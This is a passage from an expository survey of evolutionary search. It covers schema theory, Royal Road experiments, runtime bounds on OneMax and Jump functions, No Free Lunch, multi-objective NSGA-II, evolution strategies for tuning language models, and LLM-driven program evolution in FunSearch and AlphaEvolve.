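mean z in the next generation = mean z of the children if there were no selection + Cov(z of the children, relative fitness of their parents)

The covariance is positive when fitter parents have children with more of the trait. If the trait z is 1 for strings that match a schema and 0 for the rest, its mean is the schema's share of the population. A bound on the losses from crossover then turns the equation into Holland's inequality. If z is instead 1 for strings that score above some threshold, the equation describes how quickly good candidates appear, which is what a user cares about. The covariances in these two cases are independent, so schemas can spread while the search makes no progress.

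Altenberg used the second version to derive a condition for beating random search: parents' fitness must correlate with the chance that their children score among the very best. This is a more precise form of the heredity principle, and whether it holds depends on how the encoding and the operators fit the problem.

### The Royal Road experiments

If building blocks make a genetic algorithm work, it should do very well on a problem made only of them. *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, by Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, proposed designing test problems around such features. The simplest, R1, uses strings of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block scores 8 points if all its bits are 1 and nothing otherwise, so the best string scores 64. The researchers expected crossover to combine finished blocks from different strings. They expected hill climbers, which alter a single string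 bit by bit, to do badly, because a block with seven correct bits scores no more than a block with none.

They compared the genetic algorithm with three hill climbers over 200 runs. Two of the climbers moved only when a flip improved the score, and restarted from a new random string when no flip did. Neither found the best string within 256,000 evaluations. The genetic algorithm found it after an average of 61,334. The third climber flipped one random bit at a time and kept the result whenever the score was at least as good. It found the best string after an average of 6,179 evaluations.

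Accepting ties made the difference among the climbers. Most flips in an unfinished block leave the score unchanged, so the third climber could wander among equally good strings until a block happened to be complete. Mitchell and colleagues calculated that a single block takes about 301 flips. Once some blocks are complete, flips inside them lower the score and are wasted, and when one block is left only one flip in eight is useful. The expected total is therefore:

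301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549

This is close to the average they measured.

They attribute the genetic algorithm's slowness at least partly to *hitchhiking*. When a string first completes a block, it scores 8 while most others score 0, so its descendants soon take over. They inherit the finished block along with the rest of the string, including zeros in the neighbouring blocks. Almost every string then has the same zeros in the same places, and the population has converged prematurely.

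Mitchell and colleagues analysed an idealised genetic algorithm to find out how fast recombination could be. It draws a new random string at each step, and whenever the string contains a block not seen before, it splices that block into a saved string. The expected time is about 256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or just under 700 evaluations, roughly a ninth of the hill climber's. It is faster because each draw tests all eight blocks, while each of the hill climber's flips tests only one. Nobody could use this method in practice, because recognising a good block requires knowing the blocks, and therefore the answer, in advance.

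A real genetic algorithm can get closer to this ideal if selection is slow enough for different blocks to survive in different strings. Mitchell and colleagues tried this on a harder problem, R4, with 128 bits and sixteen blocks. The score started at 1 and rose in steps of only 0.2, first for completing any single block and then for completing certain groups of two, four and eight. With a population of 500, the genetic algorithm completed groups of two and four much faster than the hill climber, and completed a group of four about twice as often. Neither completed a group of eight within a million evaluations. These results were preliminary and came from 37 runs.

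Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, conclude that the building-block hypothesis is not enough to predict when a genetic algorithm will beat other methods. R1 contained the building blocks, but the simple genetic algorithm still lost to a hill climber by a factor of ten. Anyone considering a genetic algorithm would do well to try a tie-accepting hill climber first, which takes a few lines of code and has almost nothing to tune.

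### Proven running times

Another line of theoretical work proves how many evaluations a particular algorithm needs on a particular problem. It usually starts with the simplest evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent and one child. The parent is a string of n bits. The child is a copy in which each bit flips with probability 1/n, and it replaces the parent if it is at least as good. The simplest problem is to maximise the number of ones in the string.

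Suppose the parent still has k zeros. One way to improve is to flip exactly one of them and nothing else. For a given zero the probability is (1/n)(1 − 1/n)^(n − 1), which is at least 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. With k zeros to choose from, the probability of improvement is at least k/(en), so the expected wait is at most en/k trials. Even if the search has to remove all n zeros one by one, the waits add up to at most:

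en · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≤ en · (ln n + 1)

*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) derives the same order from the observation that each trial removes, on average, at least a fraction 1/(en) of the remaining zeros.

The leading term, e·n·ln n, is about 1,250 for n = 100. There are 2^100 strings of that length, or about 1.3 × 10^30, which is far too many to test. The true average is lower than 1,250 because a random string starts with about half its bits correct. *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (Hwang and Witt, 2019) gives an expansion that includes the smaller terms, which comes to about 1,070 trials for n = 100. Correcting the last zero takes about 270 of those trials, since most trials near the end either change nothing or make the string worse.

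The expected time is still at most en ln n + 2en plus a constant when each bit adds its own weight to the score, even if one bit is worth a thousand times as much as another, according to *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA* (2011). A larger population does not help much on the basic problem. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) proves that every algorithm that relies only on this kind of mutation needs nearly as many evaluations there as the simple upper bound for one parent. It also shows that 1/n is the best mutation rate for the one-parent algorithm on this problem, for large enough n.

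Counting ones is easy because every correct bit raises the score. In the *Jump* functions, more ones also raise the score until only k zeros are left, but then the score drops sharply and stays low until the string is all ones. For strings of length n = 10 with k = 3, a string with seven ones scores 10, one with eight scores 2, one with nine scores 1, and the all-ones string scores 13. A search therefore reaches a plateau of strings with n − k ones and rejects every small step beyond it.

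With mutation alone, the search can leave the plateau only by flipping the k remaining zeros, and nothing else, in one trial. The probability of this in any given trial is (1/n)^k × (1 − 1/n)^(n − k), so the expected number of trials is on the order of n^k. For n = 100 and k = 4, it is about 260 million.

Crossover can do the same in far fewer. If two parents on the plateau have their zeros in entirely different places, they differ in 2k positions, and in each of those one parent has a 1. Uniform crossover picks the 1 every time with probability (1/2)^(2k), or 4^(−k). For k = 4 this is one in 256, or about one in 700 if mutation must then leave the child unchanged, and these odds hardly depend on the length of the string.

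Such parents are hard to get because the population usually descends from the first few strings to reach the plateau, so its members have many zeros in the same positions. In a random sample of the plateau, about 85 per cent of pairs would be suitable for n = 100 and k = 4. Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener proved in 2002 that crossover helps on Jump, but only for a crossover probability of the order 1/(kn), which is far lower than practitioners use. At such a low rate, mutation can scatter the zeros between one crossover and the next.

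In *A Tight O(4^k/p_c) Runtime Bound*, Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024) obtained a much better result at higher crossover rates with a slightly modified algorithm, in which each pair of parents produces several children by crossover and only the best competes for a place in the population. They proved that the population then becomes almost as varied as the plateau allows, so a constant fraction of crossovers involve parents with no zeros in common.

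The newest bound comes from Opris and Antipov (2026), in *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*. Their algorithm regularly chooses the two most different members of the population as parents. Earlier proofs treated crossover as neutral or harmful to variety, but in this algorithm crossover increases variety. Mutation occasionally produces a pair that is further apart than any before, but a single such pair could easily disappear. Crossover makes more pairs at the same distance, which helps preserve that distance until mutation increases it further.

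| Algorithm on Jump | Order of the expected number of trials |
|---|---|
| Mutation only | n^k |
| Standard genetic algorithm, ordinary crossover rate | n^(k − 1), plus terms that depend on population size |
| Several competing children (Opris and colleagues) | μ·n·log k + 4^k/p_c |
| Most distant parents (Opris and Antipov) | k·4^k·n·log n |

Here μ is the population size. The bound for competing children requires a population of at least order kn, a crossover rate of at most order 1/k, and a suitable number of children per pair. The bound for distant parents also requires a suitable population size.

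These formulas leave out constant factors, so they compare growth rates better than actual times. For n = 100 and k = 4, n^(k − 1) is a million and k·4^k·n·log n is about 680,000, which is no real difference. For n = 10,000, the values are 10^12 and about 1.4 × 10^8. The bound for the standard algorithm is also only an upper limit. Opris and colleagues note that experiments suggest the algorithm is much faster in practice, but nobody has proved this yet.

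Jump also makes crossover look better than it is. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) points out that using crossover normally reduces the variety on which it depends. On Jump this does no harm, because the run ends with the first successful crossover, which produces the best string. But crossover also helps on a more natural problem, finding the shortest route between every pair of n places in a network. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) cites a proof that an algorithm with crossover needs at most on the order of n³ log n trials, while the one-parent algorithm needs on the order of n⁴. Crossover suits this task because a route from A to B and another from B to C join into a route from A to C.

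### No Free Lunch

Results like these hold for one problem or one family of problems at a time, and there is a theorem that explains why nobody has found a search method that is best for everything. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered all functions f from a finite set of candidates to a finite set of scores. Take any two algorithms, a₁ and a₂, that learn about f only by testing candidates and never test the same one twice. Let d be any sequence of m scores. Then:

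Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

The sum runs over all the functions, and P is the probability that the algorithm gets exactly the scores d in its first m trials. Since the two algorithms have the same total for every sequence of scores, they have the same average performance by any measure calculated from the scores, such as the best score found so far.

With three candidates, A, B and C, that each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible scoring functions. One algorithm tests A and then B. Another tests A, and then B if A scored 0 or C if A scored 1. For each algorithm, each of the sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11 occurs for exactly two functions, so each finds a 1 within two trials in six cases out of eight. Choosing the second test based on A's score gives no advantage, because across all eight functions that score carries no information about B or C.

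Averaged over all functions, a genetic algorithm therefore does no better than random search. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that someone looking for low scores does as well, on average, with an algorithm that moves toward higher scores as with one that moves toward lower ones.

The usual reply is that real problems are not a uniform sample of all functions. In most functions, a candidate's score has no relation to its neighbours' scores, and nobody tries to optimise those functions. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) informally divides functions into "nice" ones, where the scores lead the search towards good solutions, deceptive ones, where they lead it away, and random ones, which are by far the most numerous.

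Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes a later, more precise version of the theorem that covers smaller sets of functions. When every function in a set is equally likely, all algorithms perform equally on it if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that for each function in the set, it also contains every function that assigns the same scores to the candidates in a different order. For example, counting ones in three-bit strings gives the scores 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, and there are 1,120 ways to distribute these among the eight strings. Only eight of them amount to counting matches with some hidden target string. A designer who cares only about those eight can use an algorithm that beats random search on them.

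Igel and Toussaint also calculated that only a negligible fraction of all possible sets of functions are closed under permutation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody chooses problems by drawing sets at random. McDermott relays the objection that any particular set is just as improbable, including the set of problems people want to solve. The better argument is that real scoring rules have short descriptions and some structure, which most rearrangements of their scores would destroy.

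*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorem fails for functions of real numbers except in a few extreme cases. This gives programmers limited reassurance, because computers store real numbers with finite precision and so can represent only finitely many candidates.

Wolpert accepts that real problems are not uniformly distributed, but argues that this doesn't show a genetic algorithm will beat random search. A non-uniform distribution could also favour deceptive functions, on which a genetic algorithm would do worse. He shows that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it is used on, so its user needs a reason to expect a good match. McDermott thinks that common algorithms may already suit the problems people care about, without further specialisation. The two positions are compatible. The theorem gives no reason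 to avoid genetic algorithms, but their success on one kind of problem is not evidence that they will work on a kind with a different structure.

### What makes a problem hard

A score that leads away from the best solution is worse for an evolutionary algorithm than one that gives no guidance. Suppose the score of an n-bit string is its number of zeros, except that the string of all ones scores highest. Selection drives the population to all zeros, and the one-parent algorithm can then succeed only by flipping every bit at once, which has probability n^(−n). For n = 10, that is one chance in ten billion, although there are only 1,024 strings to test. Hwang and colleagues report that researchers have constructed functions on which this algorithm needs expected time of order n^n, while testing every string would take only 2^n trials.

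Small improvements can also lead toward the best solution by a path that is too long to follow. In *long path* problems, each small step along the path improves the score, but the path winds through the space of strings, and shortcuts require flipping many bits at once. Hwang and colleagues cite a proof that the one-parent algorithm takes exponential time on some of these problems. The score improves steadily for the whole run, so a user watching it would see no sign of trouble.

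Strong interactions between genes, which biologists call *epistasis*, also make the search harder. When each bit contributes separately to the score, selection can improve the bits one at a time. In a Royal Road block, seven correct bits add nothing to the score without the eighth, so the search has to find all eight without guidance. That takes about 2^8 trials, and each further bit in the block doubles the number. The needle in a haystack is the extreme case, in which all n bits form one block.

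Some interactions come from the encoding rather than the problem. Altenberg discusses a test function of two variables that has more than 500 separate peaks when mutation makes small changes to both variables. The peaks come from two regular waves. He rewrote each variable as a count of whole waves plus a position within the wave, and let mutation change the count by one. A candidate could then step from the top of one wave to the top of the next, and very few separate peaks remained. This improvement came from building his knowledge of the waves into the encoding. How rugged a problem is therefore depends on which changes the algorithm can make as well as on the fitness function.

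Slow evaluation can make an evolutionary algorithm impractical even where it would eventually succeed. The proofs above count evaluations because, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, these take up nearly all the running time in most applications. If testing a string on the Royal Road took a minute, the hill climber would finish in about four days and the genetic algorithm in about six weeks. Designers often switch to a faster simulator or a shorter test, but the search then optimises whatever the substitute measures.

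When evaluations are noisy, a search needs even more of them. Suppose the better of two candidates is ahead by 1 point and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. A single comparison then picks the worse candidate about 47 per cent of the time. Averaging 400 measurements of each candidate reduces the error rate to about 8 per cent, but takes 800 evaluations for one decision. Noise is the biggest problem late in a run, when the remaining improvements are small, as they were for Rechenberg's nearly flat plate.

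## What evolutionary search has delivered

On 22 March 2006, NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. They carried a radio antenna that looked like a bent paper clip. An evolutionary algorithm, rather than an engineer, had come up with the shape.

### An antenna in orbit

Hornby, Globus and colleagues point out that designing an antenna by hand takes a lot of time and specialist knowledge. For ST5, Hornby, Lohn and Linden used two evolutionary algorithms with different encodings. In the first, the genome was a tree of instructions that the program followed to construct the antenna. In the second, it was a list of real numbers that described the antenna directly. Mutating an early instruction can move every piece of wire that comes after it, while mutating one number in the list can adjust a single measurement.

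The two algorithms also had different fitness functions, but both favoured designs that, in simulation, radiated strongly enough in the required directions and reflected little of the transmitter's power back. The team built the best antenna from each algorithm, and in tests both outperformed the one the mission's contractor had designed by hand.

Then the planned orbit changed, which changed the requirements for the antenna. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary of the project, the team needed only minimal changes to the algorithms, mostly in the fitness functions. Tech Briefs reports that within a month they had evolved two new antennas and built and tested prototypes. NASA approved one of them for the mission, and it became part of the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

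The comparison with the contractor's antenna supports automatic design more than it supports evolution, because a simpler search with the same encodings and simulator might have beaten that antenna too. The quick redesign is a clearer benefit. When the goal changed, the engineers rewrote the score and reran the search, and most of their earlier work remained useful.

### Solutions outside the designer's habits

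The six-legged robot whose gaits MAP-Elites sorts by foot contact comes from a project by Antoine Cully and his co-workers, retold by Lehman and colleagues. Cully's team wanted a robot that could recover from a broken leg in under two minutes by trying gaits that had evolved earlier in simulation. One cell of the grid was for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground. The team expected this cell to stay empty, but the algorithm filled it with a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The measurement skipped the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position did not count. The researchers had assumed that a walking robot would stand upright, but neither the encoding nor the score required this.

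Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for real robots with two wheels and two light sensors. A well-known way to make such a robot drive towards a lamp is to let each sensor control the opposite wheel. Some of the evolved robots reversed into the light instead, and others approached it while spinning. Spinning still worked at high motor speeds, where the standard design failed. The spinning robots were also less affected by small differences between them and less likely to get stuck in corners.

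Watson and Ficici found that an extremely large share of the possible genomes produce spinning, while only a tiny share produce the standard design, which needs a delicate balance. So the algorithm is free of the designer's habits but is biased towards whatever is common in its encoding. The bias was useful here. A solution that still works after many different mutations may also tolerate small faults in the hardware, although one experiment cannot establish that as a rule.

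Peter Bentley began working on programs that invent objects after professional designers told him that a computer could not invent even a table. His program scored table designs on separate features, such as having a flat top, staying upright under a load and being light enough to carry. It produced the familiar four-legged table, but also one on a small, heavy base and one with a weight hidden inside a flat base. Someone built one of the designs, and the table was still in use nearly two decades later.

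Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising. The collection is good evidence that such results happen, but it doesn't show how often.

### Several goals at once

Bentley's tables had to be both light and stable, and goals like these often conflict. Suppose six nozzle designs differ in thrust, which should be high, and mass, which should be low:

| Design | Thrust | Mass |
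|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 9 |
| B | 95 | 8 |
| C | 80 | 4 |
| D | 60 | 3 |
| E | 90 | 9 |
| F | 70 | 5 |

The simplest approach is to combine the goals into one score, such as thrust − w × mass, where the designer chooses the weight w. The designer then has to decide the trade-off before seeing the options. A single score can also hide some options. B beats A only if w is above 5 and beats C only if w is below 3.75, so B never wins, even though it may be the compromise somebody wants.

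The alternative is to compare designs one goal at a time. One design *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. B dominates E because it has more thrust and less mass, and C dominates F for the same reason. No design dominates A, B, C or D, so these four make up the *Pareto front*, the set of designs that cannot improve on one goal without getting worse on another.

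NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm that Kalyanmoy Deb and three colleagues published in 2002, turns this into a ranking. In each generation it puts the parents and their children together, which doubles the population, and then has to discard half:

```
put every candidate that nothing dominates into front 1
set front 1 aside, and build front 2 from the rest in the same way
repeat until every candidate has a front
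fill the next population with front 1, then front 2, and so on
if a front does not fit, keep its least crowded members
```

Suppose the six designs are three parents and three children, so the next generation has three places. Front 1 has four members, so one must be dropped. For each goal, the algorithm sorts the front and divides the gap between a design's two neighbours by the full range. The sum of the results is the design's crowding distance. B lies between A and C, so its crowding distance is (100 − 80)/40 + (9 − 4)/6, or about 1.33. C lies between B and D and gets (95 − 60)/40 + (8 − 3)/6, or about 1.71. The designs at the two ends, A and D, are assigned an infinite distance, so they always stay. The algorithm keeps A, C and D and drops B. It then chooses parents by comparing two designs at a time. The one from the better front wins, and if both are from the same front, the one with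 the larger crowding distance wins.

A single run gives the designer a range of trade-offs to choose from, but the method weakens as the number of goals grows. If the scores on M goals are independent, the chance that one of two random designs dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^M, which is one half for two goals but only 1 in 512 for ten. With that many goals, nearly every candidate ends up in front 1, and the ranking hardly distinguishes between them.

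### No gradient, and a million candidates at once

Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and some useful systems have none. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model whose weights are 8-bit whole numbers. Each weight has only 256 possible values, so it cannot change smoothly. An evolution strategy can still train the model, because it only requires running the model and measuring how well it predicts the next character. The best version scored 3.40 bits per byte on test text, where lower is better. The researchers also trained a conventional model of similar dimensions by plain gradient descent with the same batch size, and it scored 3.58.

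That result took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the conventional model. It shows that models can be trained without gradients and that extra computation can partly make up for limited data. The difference in GPU-hours is a reason to use gradients when a model is differentiable and compute is limited.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy to train a model on a score that depends on how two of its answers relate: its direct answer to a question, and a second answer in which it reports on its own knowledge. Ordinary training corrects one output at a time, so it cannot target the match between the two. An evolution strategy can score them together. Reinforcement learning could probably do this too, so the reason to use evolution here is mostly convenience.

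Evolutionary algorithms are also easy to spread over many processors, because each candidate can be scored independently. The processors barely need to communicate, since each can regenerate the others' random changes from a short seed and only has to receive their scores. The bottleneck is memory. A single 4096 × 4096 matrix of weights has about 16.8 million entries, and a fresh random change to it would require storing another 16.8 million numbers for each candidate.

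Sarkar and colleagues avoid this with EGGROLL, a method that builds each change by multiplying a random column of 4,096 numbers by a random row of 4,096, so it stores only 8,192 numbers. Each change has a very restricted form, but averaging many of them removes the restriction. They tested 1,048,576 candidates per update on one GPU. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) reduces the computation needed for each change. EGGROLL tests every random change twice, once added and once subtracted, while the newer version tests it once and compares its score with the average score of the other candidates. In fourteen tests on models of up to 14 billion weights, with equal running time, the newer version did significantly better than EGGROLL in eleven and significantly worse in none.

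### Tuning the weights of language models

Developers first train a large language model by gradient descent to predict text, and then usually tune it for particular tasks by reinforcement learning. In a common method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question. The training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average and uses gradients to make the better answers more likely. PPO, an older method, usually estimates the expected reward with a second network instead.

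Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, vary the weights instead of the answers. Each round has four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise to all the weights of each.
2. Let every copy answer the training questions, always taking the most probable next word, and record its reward R.
3. Standardise the rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives each copy n a score Z_n.
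4. Move the original weights θ towards the copies that did better than average and away from the others.

If ε_n is the noise in copy n, N the number of copies and α the step size, the last step is:

θ_new = θ + α × (Z_1 ε_1 + … + Z_N ε_N)/N

The program discards the copies afterwards, so every round starts from a single model. It needs much less memory than reinforcement learning because it never computes a gradient.

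The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points. The average gains from reinforcement learning were 17.9 points with PPO and 21.4 with the better of two GRPO settings. All the methods evaluated the same number of training samples, but only the reinforcement learning runs had their settings tuned for each model.

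Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to give short answers and compared the methods on the reward for brevity and on how far the model's answer probabilities moved from the original's, where less change is better. The best evolved version had a reward of 0.919 and a change of 0.813, against 0.911 and 1.591 for the best GRPO version, so it was better on both measures. But the difference in reward is well within the variation between runs, so only the smaller change in behaviour is a meaningful advantage.

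### Later tests

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same evolution strategy code against a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO won seven of their eight comparisons. They describe the gaps as 3 to 4 points, but on Countdown with the smaller Llama model it was more than 22. Two of the models also appear in the earlier study, which makes it possible to see where the disagreement comes from:

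| Accuracy on Countdown (%) | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

For Llama, the evolution strategy's scores are nearly the same in the two studies, but GRPO's differ by 23 points. For Qwen, both methods did better in the second study, but GRPO improved far more. Weak GRPO runs therefore probably explain much of the evolution strategy's large advantage in the first study.

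Evolution did better in other comparisons. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tuned a model with 4 billion weights on four separate tasks, and after 300 rounds the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Sarkar and colleagues reached 35 per cent on Countdown, against 23 per cent for GRPO with the same hardware and time. They used a recurrent model, which leaves more memory free for candidates, and report that the two methods performed similarly on the more common transformer models. The evidence so far suggests that the two methods are roughly equal in accuracy.

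The more serious objection is that evolved models may lose abilities they already had. Abdi and colleagues used evolution to train a model on Countdown and kept testing it on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense. Its Countdown score stopped improving after about 200 rounds, but its HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best. The HellaSwag score stayed stable under GRPO. When Hoy and colleagues trained models on their four tasks in sequence, for 100 rounds each, the evolved model dropped from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent on a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO model rose slightly. On a test of following instructions, though, the evolved model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

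Both groups noticed that evolution moves the weights much further than GRPO does, by a factor of about 90 to 107 in the study by Hoy and colleagues. Their explanation is that most of this movement is noise. If the scores were completely random, the weights would wander, and after T rounds the expected distance for d weights would be about:

α × √(d × T/N)

With α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 30 copies and 100 rounds, the formula gives a distance of about 87, and the measured distance after the first task was 87.28. After 400 rounds, the formula gives 173, and the measured distance was 173.00. A run with meaningless scores would have moved the weights about as far.

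The model still learned the tasks, so some of the movement must have been useful. The rest went in directions that had little effect on the task, which also helps explain how 30 copies can be enough for billions of weights. Researchers disagree about whether this drift causes the forgetting. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a small number of the larger changes accounted for the gains on the task, and that other abilities mostly survived with suitable training settings. It attributes the forgetting to overfitting on small training sets instead, which is plausible because both earlier groups used only 200 examples per task.

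Ba and colleagues also found that GRPO improved accuracy on single answers more than evolution did, but when the models had 16 or 32 attempts at each question, the evolved models were more likely to get at least one right. In 15 of 18 comparisons on the easier training set, GRPO did worse than the untuned model with both 16 and 32 attempts. GRPO tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer. Which method is better may therefore depend on whether the user can check several answers and keep a correct one.

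### Against simpler searches

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, accepted in 2007 that evolutionary algorithms have a legitimate place but doubted their power. He wrote that even genetic algorithms with crossover rarely do better than simpler techniques such as beam search, which builds solutions step by step and keeps only a fixed number of the most promising partial ones. He also thought that evolutionary algorithms could handle designs with a few dozen elements, but that larger designs would have too many possible combinations for them to search successfully.

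The claim about size has not held up. Evolution strategies now adjust billions of weights in language models, and the proofs about counting ones had already shown that a long genome is manageable if the score guides the search. Language models are also a favourable case, because gradient descent has already brought their weights close to good solutions.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of trained models and counted how often this improved performance on a task. It did so more often in larger models. They then tried a method without evolution, which makes up to 5,000 randomly changed versions of a model, keeps the best 50 and has them vote on each answer. With the same amount of computation for training, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on models of up to 8 billion weights. Answering a question takes 50 times as much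 computation, because all 50 models have to answer it, and part of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Even so, Gan, who is also an author of the first Countdown study, had shown that one round of random changes could compete with hundreds of rounds of selection.

This supports Yudkowsky's claim about performance, as does the hill climber that beat the genetic algorithm tenfold on the Royal Road. The main evidence against it comes from proofs that crossover helps on Jump functions and on finding shortest routes, but researchers built Jump functions to be hard for mutation. The language model results cannot refute the claim, even where evolution beats GRPO, because the method uses no crossover and GRPO is not a simple search. Testing the word "rarely" would require a representative sample of problems with equal budgets, and nobody has done this. The available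 comparisons still suggest that the claim is about right for classic genetic algorithms. Whether it also applies to AlphaEvolve and similar systems, in which a language model proposes the changes, is a separate question.

Where a gradient exists, the difference in cost can be enormous. Kaya and Hashemi calculate how well random changes estimate the slope of the score, assuming that it is nearly a straight line at that scale. For a matrix of m × n weights and N random changes, each tested in both directions:

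expected squared error = (mn + 1)/N × squared length of the true slope

For a 4096 × 4096 matrix and 30 changes, the error is about 750 times as long as the slope. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, gets the exact slope for the same training examples from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Dedicated algorithms have a similar advantage on problems that mathematicians understand well. Evolutionary search with crossover needs at most on the order of n³ log n trials to find the shortest routes between n places, and each trial takes many operations. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a textbook method from 1962, needs only on the order of n³ additions and comparisons, and always finds the correct answer.

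## Language models as the source of variation

In a classic genetic algorithm, mutation makes random changes without using any information about the problem. This does little harm when the genome is a list of diameters, because almost any list still describes a nozzle. Programs break far more easily. Changing one random character in the Python line `return width * height` usually produces code that won't run, and the rare versions that do run are hardly ever better. Genetic programming keeps its programs valid, but it still makes changes at random.

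A large language model can write the changes instead. The algorithm sends the model a parent program, its score, and a request for a better version. Because the model was trained on a lot of code, it usually returns a working program that keeps most of the parent and makes a change a programmer might try. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such edits with "random character flips". The heredity principle, which random flips would break, holds fairly well for programs edited by a language model.

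*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) illustrates this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains the current version, which is 86.2 per cent accurate, and an earlier one that reached 79.6 per cent. The model proposes a larger network, with six blocks instead of three, and a different optimiser that shrinks the weights to prevent overfitting. Random mutation would be very unlikely to make both changes at once. An engineer can also read the genome to see what each edit changed, and the model often adds comments explaining the edit's purpose.

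These advantages come with drawbacks. Calling a language model takes vastly more computation than flipping a bit, so Georgiev and colleagues estimate that a search can often try thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. The probabilities of the new mutations are also unknown, so the proofs about running times no longer apply. When a good idea appears, it may come from the model's training data, with selection contributing little.

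### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in late 2023, was the forerunner of most current systems. It evolved a single Python function. Its best-known result is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, up from the previous record of 496. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three values per coordinate, with no three of the points on a line. FunSearch also found a new rule for packing items into bins as they arrive.

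FunSearch looked for programs that build an object rather than for the object itself. Georgiev and colleagues illustrate the advantage with the problem of finding a graph of 50 points that has as many links as possible but no triangles or four-sided loops. A search that adds and removes single links can get stuck on many irregular graphs. The best graph is highly regular, so a short program can describe it, while many of the irregular ones may have no short description. Searching among programs therefore favours simple, structured answers, which helps much less when the best answer has no such structure.

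AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, extended the method to much larger programs. Novikov and colleagues compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines, in Python | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Evaluation of one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
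| Effect of larger language models | No benefit | Better results |
| Scores | One | Several |

The user writes an evaluator, supplies a complete starting program and marks the parts that may change. The starting program can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. AlphaEvolve then repeats six steps:

1. **Look in the program database.** It holds the earlier programs with their scores and outputs, and combines islands with a method like MAP-Elites to preserve variety.
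2. **Choose a parent.** The system draws one program to improve and several others as inspiration. A model that reads them all can combine their ideas, which makes this step a loose form of crossover.
3. **Build the prompt.** It contains these programs, their results and instructions for making changes. The user can add equations or research papers, and a language model can suggest further instructions, which evolve in a database of their own.
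4. **Request an edit.** The model names the lines to replace and writes the new ones, or rewrites the code completely if it is short. The original system used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash for most proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
5. **Run the evaluator.** New programs can face a series of increasingly difficult tests, so that bad ones fail cheaply. For qualities that are hard to put in a formula, such as simplicity, a language model can supply an additional score.
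6. **Return the result to the database.** The child and its scores become available as material for later prompts.

Scoring programs on several measures can help even when the user cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues suspect that the model makes more varied proposals when its prompt includes programs that are good in different ways.

Each call to the language model takes a lot of computing, so many of the mathematical runs also used what Georgiev and colleagues call *search mode*, in which each evolved program is itself a search method. The program receives the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. One call to the model can thus start a search through millions of objects that takes comparatively little computing. Early in a run, programs that explore widely tend to score best, and later ones make fine adjustments. The final object often comes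 from a chain of different programs, none of which could have found it alone.

### Results in mathematics

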